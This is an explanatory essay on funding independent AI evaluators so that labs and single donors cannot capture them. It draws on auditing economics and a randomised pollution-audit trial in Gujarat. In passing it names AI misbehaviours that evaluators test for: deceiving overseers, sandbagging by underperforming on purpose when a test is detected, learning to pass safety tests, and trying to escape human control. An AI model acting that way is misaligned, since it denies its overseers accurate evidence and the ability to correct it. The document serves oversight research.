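# How to fund independent AI evaluators so that neither AI companies nor single donors control them

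## What independent AI evaluators do and how funding can capture them

Independent AI evaluators are outside organisations that test AI companies' models, or check the companies' safety practices, and report what they find. They work mainly on the few companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known in the field as labs. A lab knows far more about its own models than anyone else does. Customers, insurers, legislators and the public must decide how far to trust those models but can see very little of the evidence.

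Evaluation costs money, mainly for skilled staff and computing, and whoever provides it may gain a say in what the evaluator examines. Funders could include the lab being evaluated, a philanthropist, the whole industry through a compulsory charge, and the state. The choice became urgent in autumn 2026, after labs pledged in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators.

### Three kinds of work

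Testing models before release is the work evaluators have done longest. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these teams tested whether the model could work alone on long tasks, plan laboratory biology, carry out cyberattacks or deceive the people overseeing it. Testers often need more access than ordinary users get. Some received a version without safeguards so that they could measure the model's underlying capabilities. Some could also read the model's written reasoning, which may be the only place that reveals sandbagging, when a model underperforms on purpose because it detects a test. In July 2026 Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with earlier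 versions.

Evaluators also review a lab's risk reports, the documents in which the lab argues that its models are safe enough. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, calls this work confirmation, meaning that an outsider checks whether the lab's evidence supports its conclusion. The nonprofit METR (2026) did this for one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the lab's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own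 tests. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but it thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the lab's own early-warning threshold.

The newest kind is embedded work, in which an evaluator's staff work inside the lab with access to internal systems and employees. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a small news site, reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people into Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was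 probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026, with staff from four outside organisations.

### Why a lab's own tests are not enough

Labs also test their own models, with the advantage that they know the systems and hold all the data. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, acknowledged this in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) and added that internal evaluation was then more mature than external evaluation. It still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient, since companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

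*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with companies testing their own models. People in a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and come to share the same assumptions, so some failures never occur to them. The company also has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether a model is safe to release while wanting to release it before its competitors do, and its managers may press the safety team to test less or sign off early. An outsider can help with both problems. The paper cites government institutes in Britain and the United States that found problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. Several of the people who wrote the paper work for evaluators and would gain from more outside auditing, but the cases they cite do not depend on their opinion. The survey answer that METR caught is a smaller example,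 since it had got past whatever checks Anthropic ran on its own report.

All of this assumes that the outsider really is independent.

### Capture and the possible captors

An evaluator is captured when its choice of questions, findings or publications serves a payer rather than the public. This can happen without bribery or falsified results. An evaluator can leave a dangerous ability untested, soften a conclusion, or agree to keep a result private. Untested abilities are probably the hardest of these for outsiders to notice, because there is no result to examine. Readers also can't infer much from the verdict alone. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence and then agreed with its conclusion. A captured evaluator might do that to look tough, but an honest one would do the same if the risk really was low. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns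 that a badly built system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than people.

Three kinds of funder could capture an evaluator: AI labs, philanthropists and governments. A lab wants quick approval and mild findings. A philanthropist has no model to sell but may hold firm views about which dangers of AI matter most, and an evaluator that depends on one person's grants may study those dangers and neglect others without ever publishing anything false. A government may want good news about its national industry, or bad news about a company it has quarrelled with. Protecting an evaluator from one funder can make it more dependent on another, because an evaluator that refuses lab money has to find other funding, and in a small field that may come from a single large donor.

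### The channels of influence

Labs can influence evaluators most directly through hiring. Under most current arrangements the lab picks the evaluator, and the Frontier Model Forum describes it as ordinary practice for developers to also decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. A lab with a choice of evaluators can pick a lenient one, and the evaluators know this. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. Anthropic itself seems uneasy about the arrangement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the lab would pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that the lab's announcement also said pooled or government money would be better.

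Labs can also influence evaluators through contract renewal. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors (some decline) and promises that no payment depends on the results. That promise is useful, but it covers only the current job. A lab can hire someone else next year without saying why. Because there are so few labs, losing even one as a client would hurt an evaluator that depends on their fees.

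Control over access to its models gives a lab influence even over an evaluator that takes no fee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A lab can also let evaluators in but limit what they see. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research's embedded staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

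Access also gives the lab some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI reviews its assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable motive, but readers cannot verify it. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and it could freely state its main conclusions about risk.

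An evaluator that could not afford to run its tests at the list price depends on a lab's free computing much as it would depend on a fee. The larger the tests, the more the free computing is worth. OpenAI can compensate evaluators partly in credits for using its models. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its embedded work, according to Bot Mutiny, but it did accept free tokens, the units in which labs meter use, and spent them mostly on data analysis.

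An evaluator that owns shares in a lab loses money if its report frightens investors. Anthropic's position is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Such a ban is easy to write for the organisation but harder to extend to staff who kept shares from an earlier job at a lab, or to a donor whose fortune consists of such shares.

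The prospect of a job at a lab can also compromise an evaluator's independence. People who are good at testing models have the skills that labs want, and a researcher who hopes to join a lab next year has a reason to be agreeable this year, whoever pays their salary now. People also move from labs to evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left for METR. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in both directions. These would make it harder for evaluators to hire, since AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community is small and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

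The last channel is shared belief, along with the friendships that tend to go with it. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Critics also point to links between evaluators and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good and that has long taken an interest in the dangers of AI. A donor with such convictions need not give any instructions, because the people they fund already think the same way and choose the questions the donor would have chosen. It is debatable whether this counts as capture, since donor and evaluator may agree because both are right, but if both are wrong, neither has a reason to notice.

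Rules about funding can deal with only some of this. They can change who hires the evaluator and who renews the contract, they can forbid equity, and they can provide a budget from which the evaluator buys its own computing. They do nothing to make a lab open its systems, and they leave careers, friendships and convictions largely as they were. METR says that it takes no funding from the labs. The complaints that Curi reports concern a job move, ties to effective altruism, and the marriage of one of its lead investigators in an OpenAI incident to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. (He joined, a METR spokesperson said, after the investigation had ended.)

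### The funding designs

Some designs use the labs' own money. Under *client-pays*, the lab chooses its evaluator and pays it directly, which needs no new law or institution. In a *pooled fund*, several payers contribute, and the fund's managers choose and pay the evaluators. This stops any payer from hiring its own evaluator, although the fund's independence depends largely on who appoints the managers. A *levy* is a compulsory charge on the industry that pays for its oversight. The amount is set by a fixed rule, such as a percentage of revenue, and a lab still owes it even if it dislikes an evaluator's report.

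Other designs restrict gifts. A *donor cap* limits the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one donor or one class of donors. With a 20 percent cap, the evaluator loses at most a fifth of its income when a donor leaves, but it needs at least five donors. A *donor exclusion* bars all gifts from a class of donors, such as lab employees. It removes one group that could capture the evaluator through gifts, but makes the evaluator more dependent on its other funders.

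*Quadratic funding* is a matching formula that gives many small gifts far more matching money than one large gift of the same total. A sponsor supplies the matching pool, and the formula divides it among projects. In its pure form, a project that gets a dollar each from a hundred people receives a large match, while a project that gets a hundred dollars from one person receives none.

An *endowment* is invested capital whose yearly return pays the evaluator's costs. The donor gives the money once, so it has no later payments to withhold. The capital needed is large, since a budget of $10 million a year requires $250 million at a 4 percent return.

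With a *government grant*, a public agency pays the evaluator, usually for a fixed term. Officials and legislators, instead of labs and private donors, then have power over the evaluator's budget.

Real arrangements often combine these designs, for instance when a levy fills a pooled fund. Readers can still compare them by asking who chooses the evaluator, who sets the amount of funding, and who can stop it. The first question concerns hiring and the third concerns renewal. The second matters because a payer can keep an evaluator in place but give it too little money to do its work. The table answers all three questions for the simplest form of each design.

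| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the amount | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-pays | The lab | The lab, by negotiation | The lab |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | The payers together | Each payer, for its own share |
| Levy | Whoever the law names | A fixed rule | The legislature |
| Donor cap | Each donor | Each donor, up to the cap | Each donor, for its own share |
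| Donor exclusion | The donors still allowed | Those donors | Those donors |
| Quadratic funding | Many small givers, among projects the organiser admits | The formula and the size of the pool | The sponsor of the pool |
| Endowment | The founding donor, once | Investment returns and the trustees | The trustees |
| Government grant | A public agency | The agency and the legislature | Either of them |

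### Where the evidence comes from

Hardly any direct evidence exists on how these designs work for AI evaluators. The organisations are few, and most are young. Embedded work is only months old, and labs usually keep their contract terms private, so outsiders cannot compare evaluators that labs pay with those they do not.

A deeper difficulty is that there is no agreed right answer to check an evaluator's work against. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that a model may score well on a safety test only because it has learned to do well on that test. If an evaluator reports a low risk and no disaster follows, the report may have been accurate, or it may have been too lenient and the evaluator was lucky.

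Older fields have better ways to check whether reports are accurate. After an inspector reports on a factory's smoke, for example, a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Researchers call this a back-check, and it lets them count false reports instead of guessing at them. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from pollution inspection, financial auditing, credit ratings, medical research, journalism and the funding of public goods.

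The evidence varies in strength. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who pays the checker, can show that the payment caused the change. Natural experiments, in which a new law or an accident of history changes the payer, can show this almost as well. Statistical comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored work can reveal a pattern, but it may have other explanations, such as sponsors choosing their subjects well. Case histories show how a fund or an endowment held up when somebody powerful disliked its work, though one case may owe a lot to luck. Economic models prove what follows from their assumptions, but someone still has to check whether those assumptions fit labs and evaluators.

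## Economic models of how a payer gains influence

Economists have studied paid checkers, mostly company auditors and credit rating agencies, since at least the early 1980s. Four of their models are closely relevant to AI evaluators. All four assume the checker weighs one sum of money against another. That is a crude picture of a safety researcher, but it makes clear what a payer can threaten or offer, and how much the threat is worth.

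### Future profit as a threat

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a fault in the client's accounts and report it. An auditor may be good at discovering faults and still not report them. DeAngelo's companion paper, *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981), links this to later fees.

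Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, retrace the argument. Auditing a company gets cheaper after the first year because the auditor has learned how the company works. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid the first year's fee below cost, expecting to earn the loss back later. In later years the fees exceed the costs, a surplus economists call a quasi-rent. The auditor can earn this surplus only from that client, so the client can put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave. An evaluator that has spent months learning a lab's internal systems is in much the same position.

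DeAngelo also argued that having other clients discourages an auditor from covering for one, because it may lose the rest if caught. She concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones. But Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, noted that large firms also tend to have large clients, so the spread of income across clients may matter more than the firm's size. A client can also matter more to a local office than to the whole firm. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, calculated that the largest client of each of the five biggest American audit firms made up less than 0.2 percent of the firm's business, measured by clients' sales, while the average client made up about 8 percent in the local offices that sign the reports.

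Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that audits get cheaper with practice. This objection weakens the explanation of low first bids more than it weakens the argument about the threat, because the threat requires only that the later years be profitable, for any reason.

### When softening a report pays

DeAngelo's argument leads to a simple condition. Let V be the present value of the profit that an evaluator expects from a contract in future years, and L the present value of the other income it would lose if outsiders discovered that it had softened a report. The lab dismisses the evaluator with probability c after a critical report and with probability s after a soft one. The chance that a softened report comes to light is p. The evaluator can then expect:

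- after a critical report: (1 − c)V + L
- after a soft report: (1 − s)V + (1 − p)L

Softening pays when the lower line is larger, which simplifies to

(c − s) × V > p × L

In words, the extra chance of dismissal times the contract's future profit must exceed the chance of exposure times the income lost if exposed. A nonprofit has no profit in the strict sense, but it loses staff and projects when it loses a contract, and V can stand for those.

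A contract that yields $0.5 million profit at the end of each year for five years is worth about $1.9 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent. If a critical report raises the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the evaluator an expected 0.4 × $1.9 million, or about $0.76 million. If a softened report has a 10 percent chance of being exposed, the evaluator does better by staying honest only if exposure would cost it more than $7.6 million, the value of four other contracts of the same size.

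That is a lot of contracts in a field with so few labs. An evaluator with five equally valuable labs as clients would just break even. With three clients, it would have only two other contracts to lose, so the chance of exposure would have to exceed 20 percent.

Even this may be too hopeful, because the condition assumes that other clients leave a disgraced evaluator. In auditing, Arruñada explains, clients leave because investors assume that a firm's audits are all of similar quality, so a scandal at one client makes the accounts of the firm's honest clients less believable. In McLennan and Park's auditing model, good clients pay reputable auditors higher fees because financial markets treat them better for it. A lab has the same motive only if its customers, insurers or regulators care which evaluator wrote the report. If they don't, L is close to zero and almost any threat is enough.

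### Changing the terms

If a third party assigns the work and ignores whether the findings were welcome, a critical report no longer raises the chance of dismissal. The left side of the condition then falls to zero, and the evaluator has no financial reason to soften its findings. But if the assigner listens to the lab's complaints, and they raise the chance of losing the next assignment by 5 percentage points, honesty costs the evaluator about $0.09 million, and $0.9 million of other income is enough to outweigh that. The assigner may also have its own preferences. A fund manager who prefers alarming reports, for example, would give the evaluator a reason to exaggerate.

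A fixed fee prevents the lab from paying extra for a mild report. If the lab could offer $0.3 million more for one, the gain from softening would rise to $1.06 million, and the income needed to outweigh it would rise to $10.6 million. But under a fixed fee, as under OpenAI's promise not to tie payment to results, the lab can still threaten to dismiss the evaluator. A regulator could go further and hold every fee close to cost, which would shrink V. But this cap would shrink the profit on the evaluator's other contracts in the same proportion, so the evaluator would still need four of them.

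Back-checks make a softened report more likely to be exposed. Suppose a second party repeats a quarter of all evaluations and catches four out of five softened reports among them. The chance of exposure rises from 10 to 28 percent, and the other income needed to deter softening falls from $7.6 million to $2.7 million. A back-check still does little to deter an evaluator with a single client and no other income to lose, unless exposure also brings a fine or the loss of a licence.

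| Arrangement | Gain from softening | Chance of exposure | Other income needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab chooses the evaluator, fee fixed | $0.76 million | 10% | $7.6 million |
| Lab chooses and pays $0.3 million extra for a mild report | $1.06 million | 10% | $10.6 million |
| Third party assigns the work and ignores the lab | None | 10% | None |
| Third party assigns the work but listens to complaints | $0.09 million | 10% | $0.9 million |
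| Lab chooses, with back-checks on a quarter of reports | $0.76 million | 28% | $2.7 million |

Heavier penalties can also make auditors' reports less informative. Arruñada, drawing on earlier work by Grout, Jewitt and Whittington, distinguishes hard information, which an auditor can prove to a court, from soft information, which the auditor can observe but not prove. If the law punishes auditors too severely, they protect themselves by reporting only what they can prove, and readers lose the auditors' judgement. Much of what an AI evaluator offers is this kind of judgement, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

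### Hidden payments

Even when a third party assigns the evaluations, the lab and the evaluator can make a private deal. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper, published 1986) models such deals with three parties: a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal.

His example is a factory. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the owner, who can see that the pieces have arrived but not whether they are faulty. If no money can change hands in secret, the solution is simple. The owner pays the worker less when the report is bad, and pays the engineer a flat wage regardless of the report, so the engineer has no reason to lie.

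This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. The worker gains from a good report and will share that gain with the engineer, who earns a flat wage and so loses nothing by agreeing. In Tirole's extreme case, the reports become worthless and the owner has no reason to hire an engineer. The engineer becomes useful again if the owner later sees some evidence of the pieces' true quality and can tie the engineer's pay to it.

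In Tirole's model, the public or a regulator corresponds to the owner, the evaluator to the engineer and the lab to the worker. A fee that does not depend on results is equivalent to Tirole's flat wage, and it protects the public only if nothing else of value passes between the lab and the evaluator. Tirole expected most hidden payments to take forms other than money, which here could include free computing, better access and the prospect of a job.

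A hidden payment can also be much larger than the loss an evaluator faces from dismissal, which is at most the value of its contract. The lab can offer a bribe of up to the amount it would gain from the evaluator's silence. If a critical report would delay a release at a cost of $50 million, and softening the report costs the evaluator an expected $0.76 million, the lab could pay more than sixty times that amount and still come out ahead. A principal could try to outbid the lab by rewarding unfavorable findings, but a reward that large would tempt evaluators to invent them.

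The lab can also pay the evaluator not to look for problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore the danger when supervision is likely to turn up information cheaply. Evaluating a frontier model is slow and expensive, so this condition probably does not hold. Such a deal would also be hard to prove, because the evaluator would have skipped a test rather than made a false statement.

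Tirole suggested keeping relationships short, because people who work together for years find it easier to keep bargains that no court would enforce. But short relationships lose the benefit of the learning in DeAngelo's model. Each new evaluator has to get to know the lab from scratch, and for a while will probably miss things that the old one would have caught.

### Buying the best of several opinions

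A payer can get a biased report without threatening or bribing anyone. In 2009 Skreta and Veldkamp described a market in which every rating agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, but the issuer, the firm selling the asset, shops among the agencies for a rating it likes.

The bias can arise even when everyone involved reports honestly. Suppose a model's true risk is 50 on some scale, and each evaluator is equally likely to report 40 or 60, independently of the others. One evaluator's report is right on average. If the lab consults two evaluators and publishes the lower figure, that figure is 40 three times out of four and averages 45, which is below the true risk. With three evaluators, it averages 42.5.

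The size of the bias depends on how much the evaluators disagree. If their errors were 2 points instead of 10, shopping among three of them would lower the average by only 1.5 points. Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain the timing of the ratings failures before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without an obvious upward drift in the ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that shopping became worthwhile when assets later grew more complex. AI evaluation has no settled methods for some of the most serious risks, so honest evaluators are likely to disagree widely, and companies should gain a lot from shopping.

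A reader who knew that the lab had consulted three evaluators could correct for it, but many readers won't. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) combines three problems: agencies that understate risk to win business, issuers that buy only the most favourable ratings, and investors who take ratings at face value. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting and when an agency expects to lose less from a damaged reputation. Competition among agencies can make matters worse, so increasing the number of evaluators may not solve the problem by itself.

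In a 2009 version of the paper, Bolton and colleagues proposed combining two rules: issuers must pay before the agency proposes a rating, and every rating must become public. Without advance payment, an agency may earn nothing if its rating displeases the issuer, so it still has a reason to please. But an issuer that pays in advance could still hide an unwelcome rating unless publication is required. For AI evaluators, the equivalent would be full payment before testing starts and a public list of every evaluator the lab has hired, including those whose reports it disliked.

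### Several payers at once

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models several payers who try to influence the same agent without coordinating. Each payer announces what it will pay for each possible outcome. The payers can see the outcome but not what the agent did to bring it about, and the agent cares only about the total they offer.

Having many funders protects an evaluator only to the extent that the funders disagree, because only their combined financial incentive matters. If one funder would pay an evaluator $300,000 more for a mild report and another would pay $300,000 more for a severe one, the evaluator has no financial reason to prefer either. But five labs that each offer $100,000 more for a mild report have the same effect as one lab offering $500,000 more.

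Bernheim and Whinston also found a free-rider problem. When the agent chooses how hard to work and some technical conditions hold, each of several equal payers weighs only its own share of the benefit of extra effort against the full extra cost. Suppose five funders would each gain $0.4 million from a further round of tests that costs $1 million. Together they would gain $2 million, but none has a reason to pay for the tests alone. An evaluator with many separate funders may therefore avoid control by any one of them but have too little money.

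One proposed remedy is for the payers to make their offers to an intermediary, who alone deals with the agent. This restores the result the payers would have reached by cooperating, provided no payer can approach the agent directly.

The intermediary resembles the manager of a pooled fund, but it serves the payers' joint interest. If all the payers are labs and their contributions depend on the findings, a well-run fund will serve the labs' shared interests more efficiently than the labs could separately. The same caution applies to Bernheim and Whinston's *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), in which bidders offer a decision-maker a menu of payments for different decisions. If everyone is fully informed, the decision is always efficient in the equilibria they single out, but this efficiency counts only the interests of the bidders and the decision-maker, not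 those of the public.

### Predictions for each funding design

Under *client-pays*, the models predict that evaluators will soften their findings most when they have few clients, when exposure is unlikely, and when labs can hire several evaluators and choose which results to publish. A large client also brings more publicity and larger lawsuits, so an evaluator's fear of exposure may grow with the fee. Reynolds and Francis thought this was why the audit offices they studied were, if anything, stricter with their largest clients.

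If five labs contribute equally to a *pooled fund*, each can threaten to withhold only a fifth of the money, about $0.38 million in the worked example. When a report criticises the whole industry, all five may object together, which puts the full $1.9 million at risk again. Labs cannot withhold a *levy*, so a levy should push them towards offering the evaluator hidden favours and lobbying the legislature and whoever distributes the money.

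A *donor cap* works like the pool, by keeping each donor's share of the income small. It also has the same weakness, since five donors who share an outlook have the same influence as one large donor. Reynolds and Francis cite a similar guideline for auditors, an Australian standard that suggested a limit of 15 percent on the share of an office's fees from a single client. A *donor exclusion* strengthens the remaining funders' threats to withdraw, since each of them supplies a larger share of the income.

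*Quadratic funding* spreads an evaluator's income over so many people that no small donor can gain influence by threatening to stop giving. The match is meant to make up for the free-rider problem, which would otherwise keep small gifts too low. Only the sponsor of the matching fund can still make a serious threat. Under a *government grant*, the evaluator still depends on a payer that could withdraw its money, so it would probably be most lenient about whatever would embarrass the agency or the legislature.

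With an *endowment*, the threat is zero, but so is L, because exposure would not cost the evaluator any money. An endowed evaluator has no financial reason to soften its reports or to work hard on them, and in Tirole's model it would be cheap to bribe. Much then depends on who chose the trustees and whether they can dismiss the evaluator's managers for poor work.

### What the models leave out

All of this assumes that evaluators soften reports deliberately. A higher chance of exposure will not deter an evaluator who sincerely interprets an ambiguous result in the lab's favour, though a back-check may still catch the error afterwards. Audit firms seem to recognise this problem. Arruñada notes that some limit how many years a partner may serve one public company, partly to guard against individual bias and overconfidence.

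The basic models also leave out loyalty as a motive in its own right. Tirole cites the French sociologist Crozier, who found that foremen in the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about their own shops. Tirole treats such alliances as exchanges of favours, but some may have been friendships, which a ban on favours would not prevent. Morals can also work in the public's favour, since many people will not falsify a report even when they would gain from it. Vafai (2017) adds morals to models like Tirole's, but the basic versions predict cheating whenever the person would gain overall.

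For philanthropic funding, the most serious gap in these models is selection, since a donor can gain influence without threats or bribes by picking like-minded evaluators. Suppose ten groups want to study AI risk, five of them worried mainly about models escaping control and five mainly about fraud and discrimination, and a donor funds the first five. Each group reports honestly and would report the same if someone else paid, but the published research is still one-sided. Ratings shopping is the closest model, because it also produces a biased picture from honest opinions. But requiring every report to be published cannot correct donor selection, because the groups without funding never write theirs.

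## Trials and natural experiments that changed who chose and paid the checker

The strongest evidence on paid checkers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, as an AI lab does under client-pays. By 2009 the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had so little faith in the reports that it asked economists to help reform the system. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the randomised trial that followed.

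### The audit market in Gujarat

The court had written safeguards into the system. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. A factory that filed no report risked being closed and losing its water and electricity.

None of this made the reports reliable, as auditors, factories and the regulator all told the economists before the trial began. People in the trade said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300 at the time), and factories that disclosed a fee had paid 24,000 rupees on average. Visiting a textile mill three times a year and having the samples analysed cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The board's review of the finished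 reports was little more than a formality.

### The new rules

The trial covered 473 factories, most of them textile mills, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the economists assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept. The auditor's fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. It came from a central pot that the economists had filled with money raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then checked a fifth of the readings by arriving unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measuring the same pollutants at the same spot. The colleges never audited factories of this class, so none of the factories was a customer they had reason to protect.

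In the second year the economists also began to pay auditors for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of that year the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories still audited under the old rules, without warning their auditors, so the economists could count false reports in both groups.

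### False reports and pollution

Auditors under the old rules reported that 93 percent of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and that 73 percent were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, only 19 percent of factories were in that range and 59 percent were above the limit. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had. Many auditors seem to have written down a number just within the limit without measuring anything, even when the true reading would have made the client look better.

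Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still placed 39 percent of factories in the narrow band for particles, while the back-checks found 14 percent there.

The result doesn't seem to be due to the more honest auditors volunteering for the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Comparing each firm with itself, the economists found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the new rules than under the old ones. A stricter test, which compares each audit reading with its back-check, found an effect in the same direction for these firms but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

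Missing reports could also have skewed the results, because around 30 percent of factories filed nothing in a given year, and the most polluting ones may have had the most reason not to file. Adjusting for the kinds of factory that failed to file lowered the estimated drop in false reports from 23 percentage points to 19.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the economists measured emissions at factories in both groups, including those that hadn't filed reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new-rules group, almost entirely because of cleaner waste water. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and limiting their influence shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

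The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. The board's records suggest that factories slightly over the limit made few cuts because they risked little from an honest audit. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power over 70 percent of the time. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a factory was less than 50 percent over the limit.

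### Separating the parts

The trial cannot isolate the effect of pooled funding, because the economists had too few factories to test each new rule separately and so tested them all as one package. Nobody knows how much of the 80 percent came from the pool and how much from random assignment, the higher fee, the back-checks or the bonus.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy and the back-checks each had a separate effect. Reported pollution under the new rules had been drifting down, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonus began. Something else could have caused the jump, since all the auditors under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at the same time. After the colleges started back-checking factories under the old rules, auditors who had recently been back-checked at one of them reported more accurately at such factories.

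The higher fee probably did little by itself. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory than skipping it, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. A dishonest auditor could have kept the extra money and invented the readings as before.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the central pot would not have worked alone, because factories could still have shopped for a lenient auditor. They also argue that with back-checks but no assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win customers, and that with assignment but a fee below cost, the auditor could not afford to take the samples. These arguments rest on reasoning about incentives rather than measurement, though they agree with the models of dismissal and hidden payments.

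### What became of the scheme

The board adopted most of the package. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped to fund the trial, the board approved the changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, with random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academics. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, J-PAL, adds that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a factory. Factories pay the fixed fee, so the permanent scheme uses the industry's money, whereas the trial used money raised for research. The board was still planning random allotment five years after it issued the revised scheme, according to a notice summarised in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

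3ie thinks local politics made the reform possible. Judges in Gujarat had long supervised pollution regulation, citizens were campaigning about it, and even the industries and auditors agreed that the old system had failed.

Both organisations had backed the trial and had reason to present it as a success. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), had no such stake and was much less impressed. CAG staff reviewed 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019 for *Other important issues*, a chapter in a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. Only six audits included an estimate of the factory's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some readings did not match those taken by the board's inspectors or by monitoring equipment at the factories. The board kept the audit reports from the public, and the state had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018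 although its workload was growing. CAG concluded that these failings defeated the purpose of the scheme.

Some of the mismatched readings may be innocent, since emissions change from day to day. The CAG did not repeat the trial's count of false reports, so the fall may or may not have lasted. Duflo and colleagues had warned that it might fade, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. The CAG's review does show that random assignment cannot make auditors measure the right things, or make a regulator publish and use what they find.

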